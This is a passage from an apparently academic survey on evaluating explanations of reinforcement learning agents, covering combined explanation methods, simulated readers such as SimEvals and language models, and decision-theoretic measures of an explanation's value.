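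It isn't clear how the lower scores compare with guessing. The sample question asks participants to choose between two reward types. If those were the only options, guessing would give 50%, and only the combined group would have beaten that. But Amitai and colleagues describe both single explanations as better than random, which would make sense if participants could also answer "indifferent", as in the study by Septon and colleagues. Guessing would then give about 33%.

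The combined group's bar chart covered both the chosen action and the alternative, while the bars-only group's chart covered only the chosen action. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra bars. A group with both sets of bars but no video would have shown whether it did.

### Did the gains add up?

None of the four studies reports a test of the interaction, but the published averages are enough to estimate it for three. In this table, "neither" means a summary or random clips without further explanation.

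| Study and task | Neither | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amitai and colleagues, preferences (COViz, bars) | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.64 | +0.08 |
| Huber and colleagues, choice of agent (HIGHLIGHTS, maps) | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.71 | −0.10 |
| Huber and colleagues, important objects, in points (HIGHLIGHTS, maps) | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.73 | 2.55 | +0.82 |
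| Septon and colleagues, fast highway agent (HIGHLIGHTS, bars) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.55 | +0.03 |
| Septon and colleagues, ghost-hunting Pac-Man agent (HIGHLIGHTS, bars) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.07 |

COViz and reward bars come closest to helping more together than apart. The group that got both scored 0.64, compared with the 0.56 expected if their gains had added up. But the groups were small. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of this 0.08 difference would be about 0.09, so the gains may only have added up.

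The largest interaction, +0.82 points, is positive only because saliency maps hurt people who had random clips. HIGHLIGHTS clips with saliency maps did no better than HIGHLIGHTS clips alone. Based on the published confidence intervals, the interaction could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 1.9.

Septon and colleagues give exact averages only for two agents whose preferences were hard to tell apart, and they present both as cases where the combination helped. For the fast agent, the combined gain was roughly the sum of the separate gains. For the ghost-hunting agent, adding the bars to HIGHLIGHTS improved scores by almost nothing, and even the best group scored 0.31, slightly below the 0.33 expected from guessing among three answers.

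Newer studies don't settle the question. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* tested its summaries of a team's behaviour with 20 people and its answers to readers' queries in a separate study with 21, so its results can't show whether readers would do better with both. The goal study by Towers and colleagues also showed people one kind of explanation at a time.

### The cost of a second explanation

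Showing people two explanations together can add more time than the sum of what each adds alone. Anderson and colleagues took the control group's time and added the extra time that people spent with maps alone and with bars alone. The group with both took longer than this total at all 14 decision points. Each decision had a time limit, and the group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

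More information sometimes made predictions worse. At three decision points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the control group the most accurate. At one of them, people in the control group correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while some people with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account and got it wrong. At four other points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for explanations when they need them.

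Readers may also dislike the combination that helps them most. In the second study by Amitai and colleagues, participants answered far more accurately with the combination, but 26 of the 49 ranked it last and 28 ranked COViz first. One participant called the combination too confusing. In the first study, the summary-only group had the lowest accuracy and the highest average satisfaction (5.4 out of 7), although the differences in satisfaction weren't significant.

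### Splitting the credit

Rachum and colleagues suggest extending their planned repair benchmark so that the repairer can use several explanation methods at once. They would then use Shapley values to divide credit for the repairer's performance among the methods, as is done when dividing credit for a network's output among its inputs.

With the accuracies from the constructed example, the two possible orders give these credits:

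| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B, then A | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.125 |

The credits add up to 0.35, which is the whole improvement from 0.25 to 0.60. A's credit equals its main effect, as is always the case with two methods. In the first study by Amitai and colleagues, the same calculation gives 0.18 to the reward bars and 0.15 to COViz.

A developer can use the credits to see how much each method contributed to a joint result. They don't tell her which methods to use, because very different results can produce the same credits:

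| Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Credit for A | Credit for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.225 | 0.125 | Both |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.225 | 0.125 | A alone |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.225 | 0.125 | Both, but never B alone |

In the second row, B's credit comes entirely from readers who don't have A, so a developer who already uses A would gain nothing from adding B. For the object task of Huber and colleagues, the calculation gives saliency maps a credit of −0.36 points, which suggests that they do harm. But readers who had HIGHLIGHTS clips scored about the same with or without the maps.

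Credits also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose method B is a copy of method A, and accuracy is 0.45 with either or both. Each gets a credit of 0.10, although either one alone would improve accuracy by 0.20. The credits don't include the reader's time unless the evaluator subtracts it from the score.

The calculation needs a result for every combination of methods, and the number of combinations doubles with each added method. Rachum and colleagues plan to start with three or four methods and to repeat each test at least six times. Four methods make 16 combinations, so testing one fault takes at least 96 repair attempts. A study with 30 people per combination would need 480 participants.

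## Can a program stand in for the human reader?

A user study would cost very little if a program took the participants' place. An evaluator would give the program an explanation, ask it the questions she would have asked a person, and use its accuracy as the method's score. This would work for any type of explanation that she could turn into input the program accepts.

### Training a reader for one question

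Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, developed this idea for models that make predictions from data, not for reinforcement learning agents. They call their method SimEvals. The evaluator begins by choosing a use case, which is a question with a checkable answer, such as what the model will predict for a given person. She then takes three steps:

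1. She generates examples. Each one contains exactly what a participant would see, such as a person's record and an explanation, together with the right answer.
2. She trains a simulated reader, usually a small neural network, to give the answer.
3. She tests the simulated reader on new examples and records its accuracy.

She repeats the steps with a fresh reader for each type of explanation, and once with no explanation, and compares the accuracies.

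Chen and colleagues tested three use cases. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the output of a model that uses census data to predict a person's income. In counterfactual reasoning, the reader judges whether the model's output would rise if one feature increased. (They told human participants that the model priced furniture and that the feature was the furniture's length.) In the data-bug case, the reader judges whether the model was trained on damaged data, in which some high earners' ages had been replaced by the average, 38.

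LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by giving feature importances. Anchors gives a rule that is enough to settle the prediction, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The human results for forward simulation come from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For each of the other two use cases, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 people online, 20 for each explanation setting. Participants practised on 15 questions with feedback, then answered 15 more.

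| Use case | Explanation | Simulated reader | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

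In all three use cases, the explanations that did best with the simulated reader also did best with people. A random ranking would have picked the right ones in all three about one time in 18 ($\tfrac12\times\tfrac13\times\tfrac13$), so this is decent evidence that SimEvals can identify the best explanation when it is clearly better than the others. No method was best in every use case. LIME, for example, was the best for counterfactual reasoning but the worst of the three explanations for finding the data bug.

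Smaller differences didn't carry over to people. In counterfactual reasoning, the simulated reader did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation. People's averages were in the opposite order, although none of the differences between these three was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues warn that small gaps between simulated readers may not hold for people, and they recommend using SimEvals to choose what to put in a user study rather than to replace one.

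### Information that people can't use

The simulated readers were also far more accurate than people. LIME's importance score for length estimates how the price changes as the length increases, so its sign is the answer to the counterfactual question. The simulated reader learned this almost immediately and scored 92.9% after four examples, but some people never did. In forward simulation, the LIME explanation also included an approximate prediction of the model's output. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the importance scores, the accuracy of a simulated reader trained on 16 examples fell from 94.2% to 86.3%.

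Unlike a person, a trained program can also learn to correct a misleading explanation. If the corridor tree had its two actions swapped, a person who believed it would get every cell wrong, but a program trained on many agents with similarly swapped trees would learn to reverse them and could score 100%.

SHAP scores are a milder case, since a positive score for length doesn't mean that a longer item would cost more. In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues gave participants a careful definition of the scores, and several of them read it as a strategy and made that mistake. The final instructions were less detailed, but people with SHAP still scored 41.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to check an explanation's fidelity separately.

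A simulated reader may score low because the explanation lacks the needed information or because the program cannot extract it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the neural network with LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees, accuracy with LIME after 16 examples fell from 94.5% to 48%. By 64 examples, both readers were nearly perfect. In the data-bug use case, each question came with many records, and the network added up its internal summaries of them. A version that joined the summaries end to end scored 57.9% with SHAP, compared with 99.8% for the version that added them, and needed 4.5 times as much data to catch up.

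The evaluator also has to decide how to encode each explanation for the program. LIME and SHAP become lists of numbers, a saliency map becomes extra layers of the image, and a set of rules becomes a list with slots for features and values. Chen and colleagues suggest no encoding for video clips. They tested saliency maps on photographs of dogs, where the program had to detect that the model had learned from scrambled labels. It scored 50–65% with the maps and over 95% with the model's prediction instead. This matches an earlier user study, in which people found the same bug by looking at the prediction.

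Global explanations are also a problem if every question is about the same agent, because the agent's tree is the same in every example and a trained reader learns nothing from it. The evaluator would have to vary the agent as well. Chen and colleagues trained 10,000 separate models for the counterfactual use case, which is manageable for models with two inputs but not for agents that play Atari.

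### Rebuilding the policy from a few moments

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, avoided this problem by using readers that learn from the explanation itself. The explanation is a summary of the agent's behaviour, a set $T$ of $k$ states with the action the agent takes in each. A program $M$ receives the summary and tries to rebuild the whole policy. The best summary is the one that makes the rebuilt policy $\hat\pi$ most similar to the agent's real policy $\pi^*$:

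$$\max_{T}\ \rho\big(\hat\pi(T,M),\,\pi^*\big)\quad\text{subject to } |T|=k$$

Here $\rho$ measures how similar the two policies are, for example as the share of unseen states in which they choose the same action. HIGHLIGHTS, by contrast, picks important moments without assuming anything about how the viewer will generalise from them.

Lage and colleagues compared two choices of $M$. The first is imitation learning, which predicts that the agent will do in a new state what it did in similar states. The second is inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what rewards would make the shown actions sensible and then plans with those rewards. Each shown action $a$ in state $s$ rules out some rewards, because it must be at least as good as every alternative $a'$:

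$$w^{\top}\left(\mu^{(s,a)}-\mu^{(s,a')}\right)\ge 0$$

The vector $w$ holds the reward for each feature of the environment, and $\mu^{(s,a)}$ is the expected discounted amount of each feature that the agent encounters after taking action $a$.

The corridor shows how much the predictions depend on the choice of program. Suppose the summary has room for one cell and shows the agent going left from A. An imitator that copies the nearest example predicts left everywhere, which is wrong for B, C and D. A program that uses inverse reinforcement learning and assumes a discount factor of 0.99 values going left at one small treasure and going right at $0.99^3\approx0.97$ of a large one. It infers that the large treasure is worth at most about 3% more than the small one. If it assigns them equal values, it predicts that the agent will take the nearer treasure, which is correct for C and D but wrong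 for B.

The same summary therefore scores 0 out of 3 with one reader and 2 out of 3 with the other. If the evaluator had shown cell D instead, it would have scored 2 out of 3 with both. The second reader also misdiagnoses the fault, which is in the discount, because it can explain the agent's choice only by the agent's rewards.

Lage and colleagues tested the two readers in three environments: a 9 by 9 grid with coloured tiles, a small version of Pac-Man, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent turns two drugs on or off. They built summaries for each reader and gave them to both. The imitator rebuilt the policy more accurately in Pac-Man and HIV treatment, and inverse reinforcement learning did better in the grid. Each reader generally did best with summaries built for it, with two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the inverse reinforcement learning reader did about as well with the imitator's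 summary as with its own. In HIV treatment, the imitator rebuilt a policy from one mismatched summary that earned nearly as much reward as the original, although it predicted few of the actions correctly.

The researchers then gave summaries to 147 people, who saw either the HIV simulator (with the medical names disguised) or the grid and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table shows the share of correct predictions. The researchers had picked summaries that showed the mismatch effect clearly, so the programs' figures illustrate the effect but don't estimate its usual size.

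| Environment | Program, matching summary | Program, mismatched summary | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 0.67–0.78 | 0.33 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.25 |
| Grid | 0.78–1.00 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.37–0.38 | 0.20 |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described something like imitation, such as looking for the most similar blood test, and only one described reasoning about the purpose of a treatment. People with the imitator's summary got 45% right, compared with 33% for people with the other summary (p < 0.001). In the grid, 27% described working out what the agent wanted, 15% described imitation, and the rest were too vague to classify. Scores there were about the same with either summary (38% and 37%), but people who described working out the agent's goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation.

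An evaluator who used the imitator as the simulated reader would have chosen the better summary for HIV treatment. In the grid, either program would have predicted a large difference that didn't appear. Some participants also used features the programs didn't have, such as the agent's position on the screen or the overall shape of a bar chart.

Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe a Bayesian successor in *ToM4AI 2025*, workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. Their simulated reader keeps a range of possible rewards $R_1,\dots,R_n$ in play and updates it after every demonstration. The method prefers demonstrations with a high value of

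$$R_E(s,a)=\frac{P(a\mid s,R^*)}{\frac1n\sum_{i}P(a\mid s,R_i)}$$

where the numerator is the probability of the action under the agent's true reward $R^*$, and the denominator is the probability the reader currently expects. An action that is 90% likely but that the reader thinks only 10% likely scores 9, and one the reader already expects scores about 1. In the corridor, a reader who knew the rewards would expect the agent to go right from cell A, so the method would probably show that cell, which HIGHLIGHTS ranks third. In a toy grid with three goals, the reader's estimates of the rewards were more accurate after these demonstrations than after ordinary near-optimal play. Choudhury and colleagues still plan to compare their method with similar ones and to test it on people.

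### Language models as readers

Language models can read a written explanation without being trained for the task, so an evaluator doesn't have to design an encoding for text. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to score explanations of two smaller language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They asked the small models yes-or-no questions about unusual scenarios on 12 safety-related topics and recorded how likely each model was to answer yes. GPT-4 then saw ten similar questions, with the model's answers and an explanation of each answer, and predicted the model's answer to a new question. It did not see an explanation of the new answer, which could have given the answer away.

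The score is the KL divergence between the true probability of a yes, $y$, and the predicted one, $\tilde y$:

$$y\ln\frac{y}{\tilde y}+(1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde y}$$

A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting 60% when the truth is 80% scores about 0.09. The table shows the averages over all topics.

| Explanation | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
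| The model's own account of its reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Most attended words | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Most important words by Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

None of the four methods reliably beat the no-explanation baseline. To check that GPT-4 could use an explanation at all, Mills and colleagues replaced the small models with a simple formula whose workings they knew. A vague description of the formula reduced the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. This shows that GPT-4 can use a good explanation when there is a lot of room for improvement. The baseline error in the main test was only 0.10, which left less room, so that test may have missed small benefits.

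Mills and colleagues also had ten people spend 40 hours each making the same predictions. Overall, no explanation clearly helped them either. But on questions about hiring, the models' own accounts and the lists of important words helped people but not GPT-4, which already predicted well from the examples alone. GPT-4 was more accurate than people on almost every task. Mills and colleagues conclude that when their benchmark differs from human results, it is more likely to miss a real benefit than to show a false one. More capable language models could make this problem worse, because they may need explanations even less.

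Researchers have since used this kind of score as a training target. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a language model to give explanations of itself that help an outside simulator predict its behaviour. An explanation that does well may suit the simulator better than it suits a person. Rachum and colleagues, who plan to have a language model use explanations to repair agents, cite two warnings from 2026 about tools for auditing language models. AuditBench found that tools that score well on their own often fail to help a language model investigate another model. In Pando, most tools that look inside a model did no better than questioning it with the same budget.

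A language model can also rate explanations instead of answering questions about them. Rachum and colleagues mention work by Belouadah and colleagues (2025) in explainable reinforcement learning that used language models both to write explanations and to judge their quality. Such ratings simulate people's self-reported ratings, so a judge that imitated people well would also overrate explanations such as the next-action text in the goal study by Towers and colleagues. Using language models for both jobs adds the risk that the judge prefers text that resembles its own.

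### What agreement with people would have to show

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a published user study with seven language models as participants. The original study compared causal explanations, which state what led to a decision, with counterfactual ones, which state what would have changed it. The study covered a familiar topic (whether a driver is over the alcohol limit) and an unfamiliar one (whether a chemical is safe). Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted decisions in new cases, and rated their confidence.

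The two best models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical conclusions, including all those about predictions, but did worst on confidence. The larger version of Llama 3 matched people less well than the smaller one. Letting the models remember earlier cases tended to help, and averaging several runs improved agreement in 11 of 14 comparisons.

Six matches out of nine is weak evidence. If a coin toss decided whether each conclusion matched, one model would reach six or more about a quarter of the time, and the best of seven independent models would do so about 87% of the time. Matches aren't really coin tosses, and the agreement on predictions is encouraging, but an evaluator should choose the model and its settings on one study and check them on another. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues note that they used a single study of two similar explanations, and that the study may have been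 in the models' training data.

Language models can also fail to resemble people in ways that are hard to foresee. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had them play a money-request game that reveals how many steps ahead players reason about each other. Nearly all the approaches they tried failed to reproduce the spread of human choices, for reasons that included the language of the prompt and the role the model was given. The game doesn't involve explanations, and an evaluator who only wants to rank explanation methods doesn't need the full spread of answers, but she does need the ranking to stay the same when she rewords the prompt.

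A simulated reader could replace people in comparing methods only if its gains over the no-explanation baseline matched theirs, including where an explanation does nothing or does harm. The tests would need to include maps, clips, charts and trees, because success with two kinds of text is weak evidence of success with video. They would also need enough participants to measure human accuracy precisely. With 20 per group, human accuracy for LIME in counterfactual reasoning was uncertain by about 12 points either way, so even a perfect stand-in could appear to disagree with people.

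Evaluators also have to specify which people the program should stand in for. The user study in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had 28 volunteers, all students, and 18 of them gave themselves the highest rating for familiarity with language models. A program that matched these students might not match the public or professional developers who debug agents.

The Ms. Pac-Man study would be a good first test because Towers and colleagues have published their agents and the participants' answers. A program that could stand in for the participants should identify about half the goals from the clips, do no better than guessing with the SARFA maps, and tend to choose Survive, as they did. If it identified every goal from the maps, that would show the maps contain information people can't extract, but a developer who has to read them herself would still be better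 off with the clips.

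## Can explanations be valued by the decisions they improve?

An explanation can fail because it contains nothing relevant to the task or because readers can't extract the relevant information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, tell these cases apart by calculating how much an explanation could improve a decision and measuring how much it actually improves people's decisions. They wrote about predictive models, not trained agents, but they intend the framework for any task with a checkable answer.

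### What a signal is worth

A decision problem has a hidden fact, a set of actions, and a utility function that scores each action given the fact. (Decision theorists call the fact a state, but this is different from the states an agent passes through.) The decision-maker starts with a probability for each value the fact could take. Before she acts, she sees a signal, such as a screen, a prediction or an explanation.

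Guo and colleagues calculate what the signal would be worth to a perfect user, whom they call the rational agent. "Ideal reasoner" is a less confusing name where trained agents are also involved. The ideal reasoner knows how often each signal occurs with each version of the fact, updates its probabilities correctly and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score with signal $V$ is the benchmark, and its average score without any signal is the baseline:

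$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid v\big]\Big]\qquad R_\varnothing=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

Here $u(a,s)$ is the utility of action $a$ when the fact is $s$, and $v$ is the signal the reasoner sees. The value of information is $\Delta=R_V-R_\varnothing$. Nobody who has only the signal $V$ can beat $R_V$ on average.

Suppose the developer of the corridor agent knows that it goes left from cell A, and has time to check only one setting. She thinks there is a 60% chance that someone mistyped the discount as 0.3 and a 40% chance that someone entered the large treasure as 0.1. Checking the right setting scores 1 and checking the wrong one scores 0, so the baseline is 0.6. The distilled tree identifies the fault, because the agent goes left from all four cells only if the treasure is wrong. The tree's benchmark is therefore 1 and its value is 0.4. On a saliency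 map of cell A, the large treasure scores 0.04 if the discount is wrong and 0.005 if the treasure is wrong. If both scores appear as the same dark shade, the map's value for this decision is 0.

### When an explanation adds nothing

Guo and colleagues prove that some explanations are worth nothing to an ideal reasoner. Their Proposition 1 covers any explanation $Z$ that a program computes from a model's inputs $X$ and its prediction $\hat Y$:

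$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y}$$

The proof is that an ideal reasoner with $X$ and $\hat Y$ can work out $Z$ for itself, so also being given $Z$ is no better, and it can ignore $Z$, so being given it is no worse. Similarly, someone who could multiply any two numbers instantly would gain nothing from hearing that 17 × 23 is 391. Even the prediction adds nothing if the reasoner has all the model's inputs, since the model computes the prediction from them.

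Expecting such an explanation to help people therefore assumes that they fall short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues describe how this could happen. Some people get only a blurred version of the information in the inputs, and may find a list of feature importances easier to use. Others have the right beliefs but choose badly, and an explanation may help them judge whether to follow the prediction. But people who know nothing about how the inputs and predictions relate to the hidden fact can't benefit unless the explanation directly gives them information about that fact.

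The proposition also means that the task sets a ceiling on what any explanation can achieve. An evaluator can estimate this ceiling, $R_X-R_\varnothing$, before recruiting anyone. If an ideal reasoner with all the inputs barely beats the baseline, the evaluator should choose another task. People who start out below the baseline can still gain more than the ceiling, but Guo and colleagues regard that as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people the prior probabilities would have helped them.

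### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three values of an explanation. To calculate the second, the evaluator records the decisions people make without the explanation, $A^H$, and gives them to the ideal reasoner in place of the inputs. To calculate the third, she randomly assigns people to work with or without the explanation and compares their average scores, $B$ and $B_{\neg E}$.

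| Value | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | $R_X-R_\varnothing$ | The most anyone could gain by using everything in the inputs |
| Human-complementary | $R_X-R_{A^H}$ | The part of that gain that people's unaided decisions don't already contain |
| Behavioural | $B-B_{\neg E}$ | The change in people's average score when they get the explanation |

They illustrate the first two with a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it scores 0.5 either way. The ideal reasoner therefore orders a biopsy when the probability of disease is above 50%. The expected score is 0.8 instead of 0.5 for a patient with an 80% probability, but for a patient with a 30% probability it is 0.5, the same as without any information.

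Guo and colleagues estimated these probabilities from hospital records and chest X-rays, using two blood tests to determine which patients had heart dysfunction. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline, which they take as a sign that explanations could help. They then compared four kinds of explanation: LIME, SHAP, the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the most similar patient with a different prediction. The ideal reasoner gained more information from the similar patients than from LIME or SHAP, but the value of each kind on its own was far below 0.12.

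The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the decisions attributed to doctors contained almost nothing useful. Guo and colleagues derived these decisions by applying a fixed rule to radiologists' reports, and the rule may have discarded much of what the radiologists knew. There is no behavioural value for this example because nobody used the explanations.

### Results with readers

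For the behavioural value, Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Unaided, they did little better than guessing, and their decisions contained only about a fifth of the value available in the text. All three kinds of explanation helped:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words highlighted by importance | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
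| Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Words highlighted at random | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

In the last row, random highlighting produced about 70% of the gain even though it contains no information about the model, which makes it hard to credit the highlighting method for the improvement. Perhaps coloured words make people read more carefully. A behavioural value can show that giving people an explanation changed their decisions, but not that the explanation's content caused the change.

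In the second experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The effects of four kinds of explanation ranged from −0.02 to +0.01. Guo and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions lacked. They argue that the framework would have predicted the result. That's plausible, but they already knew the result when they did the calculation.

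Their third demonstration is an audit, in which the hidden fact is whether a language model's training data included toxic comments. They trained one model with such comments and one without, and picked one at random for each test text. The explanation came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Qwen3-14B, a language model, described each feature in words and stood in for the human auditor.

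The explanations became more informative as they listed more features, up to the three most important. At that point, their information was within about 4% of the benchmark. The simulated auditor's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but it rose by 0.02 with three and by 0.04 with five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor left most of the available information unused. Its accuracy kept rising after the information had levelled off, so the extra features may have helped by making the same evidence more obvious. It is unknown whether people would behave the same way.

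### Explanations that bring new facts

The audit doesn't fit Proposition 1. Because chance decided which model processed each text, the input text contains no clue to the hidden fact, and an ideal reasoner who had only that text would be guessing. The sparse autoencoder's features come from inside the chosen model, so they bring facts that the text lacks. (The estimates still come out positive, apparently because Guo and colleagues' method groups the input texts within groups of similar explanations. The grouped texts then carry the explanations' information as well.)

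The same is usually true of explanations of trained agents, though Guo and colleagues don't discuss reinforcement learning, so this extends their argument. In cell A, the corridor agent sees the same screen and goes left whether its discount is 0.3 or 0.2, but the bar for the large treasure is −0.27 at 0.3 and −0.08 at 0.2. Nobody could compute that bar from the screen and the action, because it depends on what the agent learned. A clip from training also contains information that the current screen doesn't, because it shows what the agent did somewhere else.

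The premise also fails in the goal study by Towers and colleagues, where the screen alone gave no clue to the agent's goal. Even an ideal reasoner who saw only the screen would have been right just 25% of the time, and people who saw the clips did far better.

The premise can be restored by giving the reader more information to start with. A developer usually has the network, the simulator, the training settings and perhaps the training records. An ideal reasoner with all of these could compute every saliency map, chart, clip and tree for itself, and would see the mistyped discount in the settings. An explanation can therefore only save such a developer effort, though it would give new facts to a user who sees only the screen. An evaluator therefore has to state what information the reader already has and include it in $X$. If the explanation still adds new facts, $R_X$ is no longer the ceiling,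 and the evaluator should use $R_{X\cup Z}$ instead.

### The goal study as a decision problem

The goal study fits easily into this framework. The hidden fact is the agent's goal, the action is to name one of the four possible goals, and the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The goals are equally likely, so the baseline is 0.25 and the largest possible gain is 0.75. The intervals in this table are probably a little too narrow, because they treat all 400 answers per method as independent even though each person gave four of them.

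| Explanation | Accuracy | Gain over guessing | Approximate 95% interval | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of similar play | 0.530 | 0.280 | 0.231 to 0.329 | 37% |
| Reward forecast | 0.349 | 0.099 | 0.052 to 0.146 | 13% |
| Next-action text | 0.287 | 0.037 | −0.007 to 0.081 | 5% |
| SARFA saliency map | 0.225 | −0.025 | −0.066 to 0.016 | −3% |

These gains are on one scale for a video, a chart, a sentence and an image, but they aren't values of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the value of information can't be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the signal. People can do worse with a signal than without it, since they may misread it or give it too much weight. The map's gain of −0.025 is small enough to be chance.

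A low gain also doesn't mean that an explanation contains little information. If the four agents take different actions on a given screen, an ideal reasoner who knew their habits could identify the agent from the next-action text alone, but the people in the study had no way to learn those habits.

A behavioural value compares people who see an explanation with similar people who lack only the explanation, so the gains are not behavioural values either. They are measured against guessing, which is the right comparison for people who have only the screen. Guo and colleagues' control group would also see the model's prediction, which for an agent is its next action. The study's closest match to that control is the next-action text. Measured against it, the clip's gain falls from 0.280 to 0.243 and the forecast's from 0.099 to 0.062.

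Even those figures don't isolate each method's effect, because the clip and forecast came without the next action. The same people also used all four methods, so what they learned from the clips may have helped them with the maps. Towers and colleagues shuffled the order of the methods, which spreads this carry-over among them but doesn't remove it.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. Some people saw only the prediction, some also saw SHAP values, and some saw SHAP values with highlights on the features where the prediction contained information that people's estimates lacked. With the main model, the average error fell by 5.96 percentage points with the prediction alone, 5.88 with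 SHAP values and 6.94 with the highlights, so adding SHAP values without highlights made almost no difference.

The highlights' advantage depended on the model. The main model used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. A second model, about equally accurate, used only features that people understood, and could add less to their judgement. With this model, the highlights reduced the error by 5.31 points, less than the average reduction of 5.96 across its three groups.

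### Rankings that hold for every task

The value of information depends on the decision, so a developer might ask whether one explanation can be better than another for every decision. Blackwell (1951) studied the same question for statistical experiments in *Comparison of Experiments*. He called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a user of the first can achieve any expected losses that a user of the second can.

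One signal is at least as useful as another for every decision that depends on a hidden fact exactly when the second signal is a garbled copy of the first, meaning that someone who doesn't know the fact could produce the second from the first by discarding information or adding noise. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for facts with two possible values. Sherman and Stein extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

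Some pairs of explanations can be ranked this way. Anyone with a tree can compute its feature importances, so an ideal reasoner never does better with the importances than with the tree. An ideal reasoner also never does worse with two explanations than with one of them. People can do worse with two, as Anderson and colleagues found at three decision points in their strategy game, so the ranking applies only to ideal reasoners.

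Most pairs of explanations can't be ranked, because neither is a garbled copy of the other. Suppose half the agents a company trains are faulty, and someone must decide whether to release or retrain each one. The clips show the fault in half of the faulty agents and never make a sound agent look faulty. The saliency map looks odd for every faulty agent, but also for half of the sound ones. The table gives the average cost per agent when the decision-maker uses each explanation as well as possible.

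| Agent | Cost of releasing a faulty one | Cost of retraining a sound one | No explanation | Clips | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Game character | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

For the robot, the clips have no value. Even if they show nothing wrong, there is still a one-in-three chance of a fault, and at these costs it is cheaper to retrain. She would therefore retrain every robot whatever the clips showed, just as she would without them. The map does have value, because it lets her release the quarter of robots that look normal, all of which are sound. For the game character, the clips have value and the map does not.

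*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives a test for facts with two possible values. For each explanation, the evaluator plots the chance that the reader's final probability of a fault is at or below each level, then measures the area under the curve up to that level. One explanation is better for every decision only if its area is at least as large at every level. Up to a probability of one third, the area is 0 for the clips and 0.083 for the map. Up to two thirds, it is 0.25 for the clips and 0.167 for the map, so neither explanation is better for every decision.

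### Choosing the utility

Someone has to decide how bad each mistake is, and the ranking of explanations can depend on that decision. The goal study counts all mistakes equally, but a developer might mostly want to catch agents that are trying to die. People identified that goal 50.5% of the time with the reward forecast and 45% with the clip, although the clip was far better overall. The difference is too small to be sure of, and the developer would also need to know how often each explanation led to false alarms. The utility could also include the reader's time, which the goal study leaves out.

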